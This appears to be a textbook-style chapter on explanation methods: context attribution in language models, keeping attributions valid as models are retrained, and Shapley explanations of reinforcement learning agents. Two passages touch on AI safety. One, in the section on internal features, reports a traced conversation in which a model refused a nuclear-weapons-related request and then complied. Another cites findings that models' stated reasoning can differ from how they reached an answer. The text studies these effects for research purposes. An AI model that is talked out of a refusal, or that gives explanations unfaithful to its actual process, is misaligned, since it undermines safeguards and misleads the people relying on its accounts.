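Leave-one-out shares occlusion's weakness with features that duplicate each other. Suppose two passages, A and B, both state the fact that answers a question.

| Passages present | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | 90% |
| A only | −0.1 | 90% |
| B only | −0.1 | 90% |
| Neither | −4.1 | 1.7% |

Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0, although the model would almost never have given this answer with both removed. Each passage has a Shapley value of 2, because whichever is added first raises the log-probability by 4, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

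ContextCite can also identify both passages, because some of its altered copies leave out A and B together. With more duplicates, a copy is unlikely to leave out all of them. If ten passages state the same fact and each has an even chance of being removed, about one copy in 1,024 will lack all ten. An analyst who makes 32 copies has a 97% chance of never seeing the answer's probability fall, in which case all ten passages score about zero. Exact Shapley values would give each passage 0.4, which may also look unimportant in a long list.

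A more direct solution is to group passages that state the same fact and remove each group as a whole. Here the group scores 4. The zeros from leave-one-out are still useful to someone who wants to change the answer by correcting a single document, because they show that this won't work.

Duplication like this affects real tests. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave models six passages with each cybersecurity question. For the largest model, they used a method called TracLLM to pick the three most important passages. Those three alone improved the model's accuracy as much as all six did. Yet removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain, because the other three passages contained much of the same information.

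### When the model already knew the answer

The model may also have learned the fact in training. This has the same effect as another copy of the passage, except that no change to the prompt can remove it. If the model would give the answer a log-probability of −0.1 without any passages, every passage scores zero, even one that states the answer word for word.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three open models further on a set of documents and comparing the attributions before and after. They argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep the same rank whether or not the model has also learned its content. The rankings from four methods changed considerably. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top few places carry most of the weight.

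Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the scores could show where an answer came from. Half of the passages for each question came from documents used in the extra training, and half came from documents not used in that training. They converted each method's scores into a guess about which half a passage belonged to. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The interpretation of the first result depends on what "contribute" means. If a model no longer needs a passage, a score of zero correctly describes the effect of deleting the text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the passage is irrelevant to the answer. Trinh and colleagues make this distinction between the contribution of a text and the contribution of the knowledge in it. The second result arises partly because none of the methods was designed to make that guess.

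Measuring the probability of the original answer with no context, which takes one extra query, helps to distinguish the cases. If the probability hardly changes, low scores for individual passages don't show whether those passages support the answer. If it falls sharply but every passage scores zero, duplicates are the likely explanation.

### Making removal a fair test

Removing text can create an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting a word may lower the answer's probability because the sentence is now ungrammatical, not because the word was important.

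Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in that place. A token's attribution is

log [ p(answer | prompt) / p(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The second probability is the average of the answer's probability over every token that could fill the position, weighted by how likely each token is given the rest of the prompt. These likelihoods come from the model itself. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 when the prompt contains "black", "black" has a 10% chance of appearing in that position, and no other word would lead to this answer. The second probability is then 0.08, and the attribution is log 10, or about 2.3. This method is the conditional value function applied to text. It takes a lot of computation because the full sum has a term for every token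 in the model's vocabulary.

A developer can instead train the model to handle missing text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Throughout training, a special mask token replaced some of the words, and the model learned to fill them in. The mask therefore came to mean "no information here", which makes it a natural baseline. Madsen and colleagues contrast it with the baselines analysts use for ordinary language models, such as strings of zeros or padding. Those models never learned to treat such inputs as missing information, so their responses may be arbitrary.

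On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Nguyen, who also worked on Steerling-8B, found that even with a meaningful baseline, the model's Integrated Gradients attributions missed their required total by 13% after 2,048 steps. The error generally fell as the number of steps rose. Masking also doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because when passage A is masked, the model can still get the same fact from passage B.

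### Tracing an answer through the model's internal features

Removing a paragraph from the prompt can show that it mattered, but not what information the model used from it. Some researchers therefore trace influence through patterns inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the activity of a language model's layer into a limited number of patterns. People can describe many of these patterns in words, such as "stock investment advice". The interpretability literature also calls these patterns features, but they are parts of the model's activity, not its input.

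Long texts contain too many such patterns to inspect one token at a time. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's activity over a whole message or paragraph before breaking it down into patterns. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly each pattern affects patterns in later layers and the output. Adding up the effects that start in one paragraph gives that paragraph's share of the attribution.

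They tested this with a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. For each question, they compared the relevant paragraph's share with its share for a neutral request. Four of the eight results are below.

| Question | Relevant paragraph | Share, neutral request | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's your name and who created you? | Identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
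| What is 347 multiplied by 28? | Mathematics | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| Write a sonnet about the sea | Poetry | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Which fish live near coral reefs? | Marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

The relevant paragraph's share rose in all eight cases, and did so again with two other kinds of autoencoder. The increases were small, ranging from 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points across all three kinds. The mathematics paragraph reached only 7.0% for the multiplication question, less than the 8.3% that each of 12 paragraphs would get in an even split. In four of the eight cases the relevant paragraph stayed below that level, so an analyst who looked for the largest share would have picked the wrong paragraph. The method worked because it compared the shares with those for a neutral request.

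Der and colleagues checked the estimated links by strengthening one pattern and measuring the change in another. In 36,000 such tests, the direction of the change almost always matched the estimate. The size of the change matched less well in longer conversations, where there is a buildup of effects that a gradient can't capture.

The method can also suggest how an earlier message led to a later one. In one 14-message conversation, a model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues traced the nonsense to a pattern labelled as detecting attempts to override safety rules, and then to earlier messages about nuclear weapons. They selected this chain by hand from a graph with about 1,300 nodes, and an AI model wrote the labels, so the chain is better treated as a hypothesis.

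Other work ranks the network's internal components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write that altering components one at a time is usually reliable but slow, while gradients are fast but can miss components that matter. Their method learns a ranking by training. At each step it keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, replaces the activity of the others with activity from a contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues warn that this score can overlook how well a method does with very few components, so they also report a second measure. Such a ranking identifies the parts of the network that produced an answer, but an analyst still has to connect them to the input to find the responsible part of the prompt.

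### Attention weights

Most language models use attention, a mechanism by which each position in a text collects information from earlier positions. The attention weights set how much each earlier position counts, but they don't show on their own which words mattered to the answer. A position's contribution is its weight multiplied by the information stored there, so a token with a weight of 0.9 adds nothing if the information it passes on is all zeros. Models also have many layers, and in the later ones each position holds information from many different words.

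Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often agree poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation.

Recent tests suggest that the usefulness of attention depends on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *Tokengeist*, ContextCite found the links between messages better than attention for only two of four models on one set of conversations (55.3 against 52.3 for one of the two). Attention needed only one reading of the conversation, so it is a reasonable way to quickly find candidate inputs, which the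 analyst can then check by removing them.

### Citations and the model's own explanations

Many AI systems add citations to their answers. A citation points to a source that is supposed to support a statement, whereas context attribution is meant to identify the source that led the model to make it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a source can do one without the other. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but the misread passage still caused it. A model can also answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees, in which case the document supports the answer but didn't cause it. Readers can check whether a source supports a statement by opening it, but checking whether it influenced the model requires removing the source and scoring the answer again.

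Developers can try to train a model to cite the sources its answer depends on. According to Trinh and colleagues, a 2025 method called SelfCite rewards a model for citations that pass removal tests. They warn that a good source may earn little reward if the model had already learned the fact in training, a problem these rewards inherit from the tests.

A model can also explain its answer in words, but Madsen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that this stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer. Ordinary training rewards a model for plausible text, whether or not that text describes the model's calculations.

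In a model that generates text from left to right, an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning that comes before the answer is part of the input for every later token, so an analyst can delete or change a step and see whether the answer's probability falls. If it does, the model used that text, but it may also have relied on something in the prompt that is missing from the reasoning.

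## Keeping explanations valid while the model keeps learning

The methods so far all explain a fixed model, but many deployed models keep changing. A lender may retrain its scoring model each month, and an online learning system adjusts its parameters after every new case. An attribution computed in March still applies to the March decision, but it may not describe how the lender scores the same form in April. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that most explanation methods still assume that the model is trained once and the data do not change.

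### Parameters, baseline and data

An applicant's attributions can change even if her form stays the same, because new training changes the model's parameters. If the lender compares her with recent applicants, the baseline also changes as new people apply.

Changes in the data can cause both. Let X stand for the features and Y for the correct answer, here whether a borrower repays. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of X and Y, and distinguish two kinds:

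- **Real concept drift** changes P(Y | X), the relation between features and correct answers. For example, rents rise, and people with low incomes default more often than before.
- **Virtual concept drift** changes P(X), the mix of cases, but not P(Y | X). For example, the lender starts advertising to students and gets more low-income applicants, but each kind of applicant repays as often as before.

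Some researchers call only the first kind concept drift and the second data drift or covariate shift.

Virtual drift doesn't change the best possible scoring rule, but it can change the rule a model learns, because the model trains on a different mix of examples. It can also change attributions when the model is frozen, because it changes the reference group. In the earlier example where half of that group has a low income, the refused applicant's share for income is −6.25 instead of −12.5, although the lender's formula is the same.

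### The same score for a different reason

Now suppose the lender retrains its model and the formula becomes

score = 60 − 15a − 10b − 5ab

The approval threshold is still 52, and the baseline is again the single reference applicant with neither problem.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60, approve | 60, approve |
| Low income only | 55, approve | 45, refuse |
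| High debt only | 50, refuse | 50, refuse |
| Both | 30, refuse | 30, refuse |
| Income's share, for an applicant with both | −12.5 | −17.5 |
| Debt's share, for an applicant with both | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The applicant still scores 30 and the lender still refuses her, but the main reason has changed from debt to income. Someone who monitored only her score would miss this change.

The advice she received is also out of date. Before the update, clearing her debt would have raised her score to 55 and got her approved. Now, if she spends a year paying it off and reapplies, she will score 45 and the lender will refuse her. Raising her income alone would give her only 50, so no single change is enough anymore.

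### Detecting outdated attributions without recomputing them

Recomputing every past attribution after every update is usually too slow. Haug and colleagues propose CDLEEDS, a method for detecting which attributions need recomputing. It relies on completeness, the property that attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. If the applicant's score fell from 30 to 28, the baseline output or at least one of her attributions must have changed. Any change in the output therefore means that part of the old explanation is out of date.

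That part may be only the baseline. If the lender took 2 points off everyone's score, the reference applicant would score 58 and the shares would stay the same. CDLEEDS therefore monitors the output minus the baseline output. If this difference changes, the attributions must have changed too, since they add up to it. The check requires only two model outputs, regardless of the number of features, and doesn't involve computing any attributions.

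The check detects only changes in the sum of the attributions, so it misses any change that leaves the sum the same. In the loan update, the difference was −30 both before and after, even though 5 points moved from debt to income.

CDLEEDS, however, sorts incoming cases into groups of similar ones rather than checking old cases one at a time. It does this with a tree that adds and removes branches as the data change. For each group, it keeps a window of recent cases, up to 200 in the experiments, and records each case's output minus the baseline output at the time the case arrived. If a statistical test finds that the averages of the older and newer halves of the window differ significantly, CDLEEDS reports that attributions for similar cases have probably changed. Haug and colleagues introduced the groups to save computation and reduce false alarms from noise, but looking at neighbouring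 cases can also reveal a swap.

Suppose the applicant's group contains equal numbers of people with only low income, only high debt, and both. Their average difference from the baseline was −15 before the update and is −18.3 after it, because those with only low income each lost 10 points. With enough cases, the test would detect this change.

The group has to be wide enough to include those people. Haug and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only three yes-or-no entries, two applicants who differ in one entry fall well below that, so her group would contain only people identical to her and the swap would go unnoticed. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the group's average. If the update had also raised the score for high debt alone from 50 to 60, the average would have stayed at −15, while the applicant's shares would have moved even further,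 to −22.5 for income and −7.5 for debt.

Haug and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with a logistic regression model that kept learning. They followed 100 cases in each dataset and recomputed a case's SHAP values only when CDLEEDS detected a change or moved the case to another group.

| Dataset | Fewer recalculations | Average error in SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 80% | 0.10 |
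| Bank marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (IQ test answers) | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity prices | 56% | 0.11 |

They call these errors negligible because some attributions were as large as 17.5 or −24. But an error of 0.45 could change the order of two features with small attributions.

### How much of an old explanation survives

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how well explanations from an old fraud detector describe its successors. The detector was an isolation forest, which gives a transaction a high score if a few random splits of the data can separate it from the rest. For each transaction, Ozechi set the five features that an explanation ranked highest to typical values and measured how far the new detector's score moved.

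Features chosen by the old explanation moved the score 72–77% as far as features chosen by a fresh one, but still about 14 to 16 times as far as five random features. The gap between the old and fresh explanations did not grow over the four periods tested. Ozechi concludes that an explanation applies to the model that produced it, and that anyone who needs an accurate account of current decisions should generate a new one after each update.

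The old explanations may have done this well partly because the two detectors were similar. In this comparison, each new detector trained on all the data up to its period, including all of the old detector's training data. The test also covers only one dataset and one kind of detector, and averages are a poor guide to any one transaction.

Explanations of finer detail can carry over less well to later years. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) examined which of 16 weather and soil conditions accounted for maize yields. It compared each explanation built from past years with one built from the following year, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Explanations of average yield at a location carried over well, with a median similarity of 0.83. Explanations of how genetically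 different plants respond to those conditions had a median of 0.30, and individual years ranged from 0.006 to 0.82.

Noise did not explain the low values. From 2020 to 2023, resampling the data within one year gave similar explanations of the genetic differences (0.77–0.95), but the match with the following year was only 0.01–0.36. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi split the locations at random instead of by date, the median rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Finding out how long an explanation will last therefore requires testing it on later data.

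An explanation can stay the same even when the model no longer works well. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) trained tree-based models, then added noise to the test data while leaving the models unchanged. The features that TreeSHAP ranked highest could stay the same while accuracy fell and false positives rose sharply for protected groups. The attributions could still be correct, because the models' rules had not changed. In the loan example, if low-income borrowers began to default more often and the lender kept its old formula, the shares would still be −12.5 and −17.5, and they would correctly describe a formula that had become too lenient. *FMMO* recommends monitoring the input data and the model's estimated accuracy alongside the explanations, and auditing the model if any monitor raises an alarm.

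### When advice expires

A counterfactual explanation can be easier to check than an attribution. It gives an altered input and the outcome that input should produce, so checking it takes one query to the updated model. The loan applicant's altered form now scores 45, so the advice based on it no longer works.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how often this happens. They used a method designed to keep counterfactuals valid when a model changes. After generating counterfactuals for an initial model, they let the model learn from 2,000 more examples while the data slowly changed. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that still led to the intended outcome, for two kinds of model and three standard generators of artificial data.

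| Data stream | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 29% | 35% |
| Sine | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 100% | 99% |

In the first stream, the boundary between the two classes turns steadily, so cases that used to be safely on one side end up on the other. The 35% figure varied widely between runs. How long advice stays valid depends on how the data change, so these results don't establish a general lifetime for it.

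Kostrzewa and colleagues also propose a way to maintain advice. For each person, the system stores the original input, the altered input, the desired outcome and a mark showing whether the advice is still needed. At regular intervals during learning, it applies three rules:

1. If the model now gives the desired outcome for the original input, retire the advice, because the person no longer needs to change anything.
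2. If the altered input no longer gives that outcome, or the model's probability for it has fallen below 0.6, repair the advice.
3. Otherwise, leave it alone.

A repair moves the altered input a small step towards recent cases with the desired outcome, while pulling it back towards the person's original input. The simpler of the two versions tested kept 99–100% of the counterfactuals valid in all six settings.

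The repaired advice often required larger changes than necessary. For logistic regression on the first stream, the average distance from the original input was 0.57, compared with 0.29 for the nearest recent case with the right outcome. Kostrzewa and colleagues accept these larger changes so that the advice resembles real successful cases. They call the work a proof of concept because all the data were synthetic and had few features.

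Repairing advice does not help a person who has already followed the old version. The applicant who cleared her debt would learn only that she must now raise her income too. A lender could reduce this risk by giving the advice an expiry date, or by warning her that a score of 55 would be only 3 points above the threshold. Whether the lender must honour its earlier advice is a legal question.

### Tracking importance while the model learns

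Some methods update measures of importance with every new case. These are global measures, so they cannot explain one applicant's refusal.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's value is swapped for another case's value. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, make it continuous. For each new case, iPFI replaces the feature's value with one from an earlier case, measures the increase in error λₜ, and updates a running average:

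importanceₜ = (1 − α) × importanceₜ₋₁ + α × λₜ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose weight. With α = 0.01, the running average behaves roughly like an average of the last 199 cases. If a feature's true importance jumped from 10 to 20, the running average would take about 69 cases to reach 15. A larger α makes the average react faster but also makes it noisier. In a stream of electricity data, iPFI showed that the model had come to rely on different features, although its performance had not visibly changed.

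*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) does the same for SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall reduction in error among its features. For each new case, iSAGE adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each reduces the error, and updates running averages. Ordinary SAGE can give wrong values when the data or the model changes, because it mixes old cases with new ones. iSAGE fills in absent features mostly from recent cases, and has separate versions for the marginal and conditional value functions.

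A sudden change in global importance is a good reason to recompute individual explanations. Stable importance is weaker evidence that the existing explanations still hold, because an update that affects only a small group of applicants may hardly change the average.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Before replacing version A with version B, a developer can explain the same inputs with both and subtract. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the change in a feature's attribution as

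Δaᵢ = aᵢ(B) − aᵢ(A)

and use the same baseline and the same class for both versions, so that differences come from the models. With Shapley values, the loan update gives Δ = −5 for income and +5 for debt.

Hemmat and Fatemi use occlusion, which gives a different answer. Removing debt used to add 25 points to the applicant's score and now adds only 15, so debt's attribution changes from −25 to −15. Income's attribution stays at −20, so occlusion assigns the whole change to debt. Under both methods, income replaces debt as the leading reason, but the methods disagree about which attributions changed. The occlusion changes also add up to +10, although the applicant's score did not change. Hemmat and Fatemi report the average size of such mismatches as a warning that occlusion may be unreliable for that update.

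They compared 45 pairs of models, covering five types of model and three small datasets. In five pairs the changes were cosmetic, such as a different search procedure for finding the same nearest neighbours, and the ten most important features were identical. Changing the form of boundary a model could draw, or letting its decision trees grow deeper, produced much larger differences. In several pairs, the total change in attributions was almost perfectly correlated with the change in output. Some correlation is expected, because occlusion computes its attributions from those outputs. The loan update would also do badly on a test of whether the two change together, since its attributions changed and its output did not.

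Other measures reduce the comparison to one number. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, score consistency between versions as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the two sets of attributions. If d is the straight-line distance, the loan update scores 0.12 when attributions are in points and 0.81 when they are fractions of the total, so the score means little unless the analyst states the units. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) avoids that problem by using ranks. It measures drift in a language model during training as 1 minus the rank correlation between successive token attributions, averaged over a fixed set of examples. For the loan applicant's three features, ranked by size, the drift is 0.5.

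A high consistency score is not always desirable. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method that gives the same explanation for every input would score perfectly but be uninformative. The loan formula changed, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

Developers can also try to make the model itself drift less. Continual learning trains a network on new data while aiming to preserve what it learned earlier. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) presents a method that steers the network's attention towards meaningful concepts, because pixel-level heat maps are too unstable to guide it. The paper reports the best performance to date on five benchmarks, especially on data unlike the training data.

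For language models, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that subtracting two explanations is only a first step. Its example is a hypothetical medical assistant that recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before a change and 20% after it. Integrated Gradients, run on the same prompt with both versions, might show that words such as "mild" had gained influence and "chest pain" had lost it, but this would only describe the shift, not establish that the change caused it. The paper would also require a control, to check that an unrelated change does not have the same effect, and an experiment showing that altering the suspected cause alters the behaviour. In the example, the developers had changed only the prompt that tells the model to reason step by step, so the prompt has to count as part of the version even when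 the parameters stay the same.

### Which new examples moved the output

Comparing attributions shows how the model's use of the form changed, but not which new training records caused the change. Training-data attribution addresses that question.

Removing a training record and retraining the model shows directly how that record affected an output, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues describe two faster approaches. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record from the gradients and curvature of the model's error, but they rest on mathematical assumptions that modern networks often violate. At each training step, TracIn compares the direction in which a record pushes the parameters with the direction that would reduce the error on the case being explained. If the directions agree, the record gets positive credit. TracIn suits a model that keeps learning, provided the developer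 saved its parameters along the way.

The lender should trace the output that changed, which is the score the applicant would get after clearing her debt. The update lowered it from 55 to 45. Her current score stayed at 30, so asking which records moved that score would miss the update's effect on her. The cause might be a recent group of borrowers with low incomes and little debt who failed to repay. Removing only one borrower's record might change almost nothing if the model learned the same thing from the others, so the lender should also test removing them as a group.

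### What to store and when to recompute

A lender can explain an old decision only if it can still identify the model that made it. The safest procedure is to compute the explanation at the time of the decision and store it with everything needed to repeat the calculation.

| What to store | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Model version, with any threshold, data processing or system prompt | The formula before the update; approval at 52 |
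| Input, as the model received it | Low income, high debt, and the postcode |
| Baseline | The reference applicant's actual entries, not just "a typical applicant" |
| Method, value function, random seed and software versions | Exact Shapley values, single reference; no seed needed |
| Output and explanation | 30; income −12.5, debt −17.5, postcode 0 |
| Advice, as a complete altered input with its promised outcome | Low income, low debt: 55, approve |

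The random seed matters for explanation methods that sample, because runs with different seeds can give different explanations even if the model hasn't changed. Hemmat and Fatemi fix their seeds and record software versions for the same reason. Ciaperoni and colleagues add the datasets and settings behind each update, which data attribution would also need. If a model learns after every case, storing a full copy each time may be impractical. The developer can instead save occasional copies and an ordered log of the updates between them, or at least compute each explanation before the next update.

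Whether to recompute depends on what the person wants to know:

- **"Why did you refuse me in March?"** Use the stored explanation, or rerun the March version. Running the current model would tell the applicant that income was the main reason, which was false in March.
- **"What should I do now?"** Recompute with the current model and a current baseline.

After each update, the lender should also resubmit to the model all advice that people may still be following, and contact those for whom it no longer works. For attributions still in use, it can rescore the original input, the baseline and a few altered copies of the input. In the loan example, the scores of the original input and the baseline would stay the same, but the copy with low income and no debt would score 10 points lower. If any of these scores has changed noticeably, the lender should recompute the attribution. For a small model,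 it's simpler to recompute all the attributions. If only the comparison group used as the baseline has changed, the lender should recompute the attributions and state both the old and new baselines, so that nobody thinks the scoring rule has changed.

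## Explaining the actions of an agent trained by trial and error

A loan model's score for one applicant has no effect on the next form it receives. Other systems take a series of actions, each of which changes the situation they face next. Many of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and receives rewards. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the position of the pieces in a game, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s. The return is the sum of all later rewards,

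G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. The expected return of a state is the average return from there if the agent keeps following its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase it. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct.

### One road sign and three questions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car that navigates by road signs. Each sign has two features, a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the car turns right. At the second it reads "left, 2 miles", and the car turns left and arrives. Turning left at the first junction would also have taken the car to its destination, by a route of the same length.

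The first sign determined which way the car turned but made no difference to the length of the journey. A passenger could also use the sign to estimate how far there was left to go, whether or not the car used it. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome it obtains and the prediction of that outcome. Shapley values divide each one among the features, but each needs its own value function. Write K for the set of known features:

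- **Behaviour:** v(K) = E[π(S, a) | S_K = s_K]. This is the probability of the action, averaged over the states the agent visits in which the known features have the same values as in s.
- **Outcome:** v(K) is the expected return from s if the agent uses those averaged probabilities whenever it is in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
- **Prediction:** v(K) = E[v̂(S) | S_K = s_K], where v̂ is an estimate of the expected return, made by the agent or by an observer.

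In the example, each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, with no discounting. The return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The car makes half its decisions at each junction. The table shows the calculation for the first junction.

| Known features | Probability of turning right | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 8 | 8 |
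| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| **Shapley value of each feature** | **+0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so the two share the credit equally. Without either feature, the car turns right half the time, but it still obtains 8 because both routes are equally long. The prediction without the sign is the average of 8 and 9. Reading the sign lowers the prediction because it shows that the car is at the junction farther from its destination.

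At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the journey with a return of −1. Without the sign, the car would turn the wrong way half the time and get an average return of 4 instead of 9. Each feature's attribution is now 2.5 for the outcome but still 0.25 for the choice of turn.

The distance gets half the credit even if the car's policy uses only the direction, just as the unused postcode shared income's credit when it revealed income. For such a policy, the marginal value function would give direction 0.5 and distance 0. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one can create impossible states, such as a sign reading "right, 2 miles".

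Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's estimate of its return. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour. In their example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player faces a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every position, and every attribution for the prediction is also zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent has to see the opponent's two marks to block it, and the outcome explanation gives those two squares the most credit.

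A feature's contribution can be positive in one explanation and negative in another. In a two-letter version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue made the agent's next guess more likely and improved its outcome, but lowered the predicted return. The clue left two possible codes, while a different clue would have left only one.

Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour attributions always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, so the average doesn't give a general picture of the agent. In the car example, the distance contributes +0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

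### Estimating the values with neural networks

An exact explanation of an agent requires the usual evaluation of every subset of the features, and it can also require averaging over all the states for each subset. Beechey and colleagues describe a Minesweeper game on a 4 by 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit of exact calculation. Explaining outcomes requires especially heavy computation, because every combination of a state and a set of known features creates a slightly different policy, whose return has to be estimated.

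Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace these calculations with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, works as follows:

1. A network receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the action's probability. Different states can look identical once masked, so the network's best answer is their average, which is the value function for behaviour.
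2. For outcomes, another network learns the expected return. It receives the state being explained and the set of known features as extra inputs, so one network covers every combination.
3. A final network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features in a state at once. Its training uses the same subset weights as KernelSHAP, and a correction afterwards makes the values add up to the required total.

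Beechey and Şimşek could compare the results with exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.1.

They then trained the behaviour networks on larger versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the final one 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. They did not record the computing time. Nobody can calculate the exact values for games this large, so the networks' accuracy on them is unknown. A low training error for the final network shows only that it agrees with the first network, which may be wrong.

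A shortcut removes the first network by training the final network, at each update, on the action probability in one randomly drawn state that matches the known features. In the small game, this halved total training time and gave more accurate results.

FastSVERL can also explain an agent that is still learning. When the explanation networks were updated only once or twice for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply as the agent's policy changed. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

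### Heat maps of game-playing agents

Researchers had already been explaining agents with heat maps for years, mostly agents that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how the network's outputs changed. They coloured a region blue if it affected the choice of action and red if it affected the estimated return, which correspond to behaviour and prediction in the later framework. They also used the maps to investigate why weak agents made bad decisions.

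In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used such heat maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

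Atrey and colleagues turned three such interpretations into testable claims. Blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never show, so they used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game itself. They moved objects or altered the score, then drew new heat maps. If an agent had learned to aim at a gap in a wall, for example, the gap should stay bright on the map wherever the researchers move it.

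| Claim suggested by the heat map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims the ball at a gap in the wall of bricks | Mirror the bricks or shift them sideways | The gap's brightness depended on its position |
| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the score's brightness followed much the same pattern |
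| In Amidar, the agent watches for enemies that come close | Move enemies closer or farther away | An enemy's brightness had almost no relation to its distance |

The Breakout result rules out a general skill of aiming at gaps, though the agent might still have learned to use a gap where it usually made one. In Amidar, the heat map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score hurt the agent's play. But the map could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm. Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but that an explanation needs other evidence. They tested three kinds of heat map on two games, using agents trained by one method.

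Later work has made the maps more systematic. *VisionMask*, from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), trains a separate network to draw a map for each action. In six environments, it scored higher on faithfulness than the methods it was compared with. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the maps change during training, instead of judging a few frames by eye. It also describes a 2021 study in which agents' maps became more like human players' gaze patterns as the agents improved. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, object to using human gaze to check heat maps, because human gaze isn't evidence of the agent's own computation.

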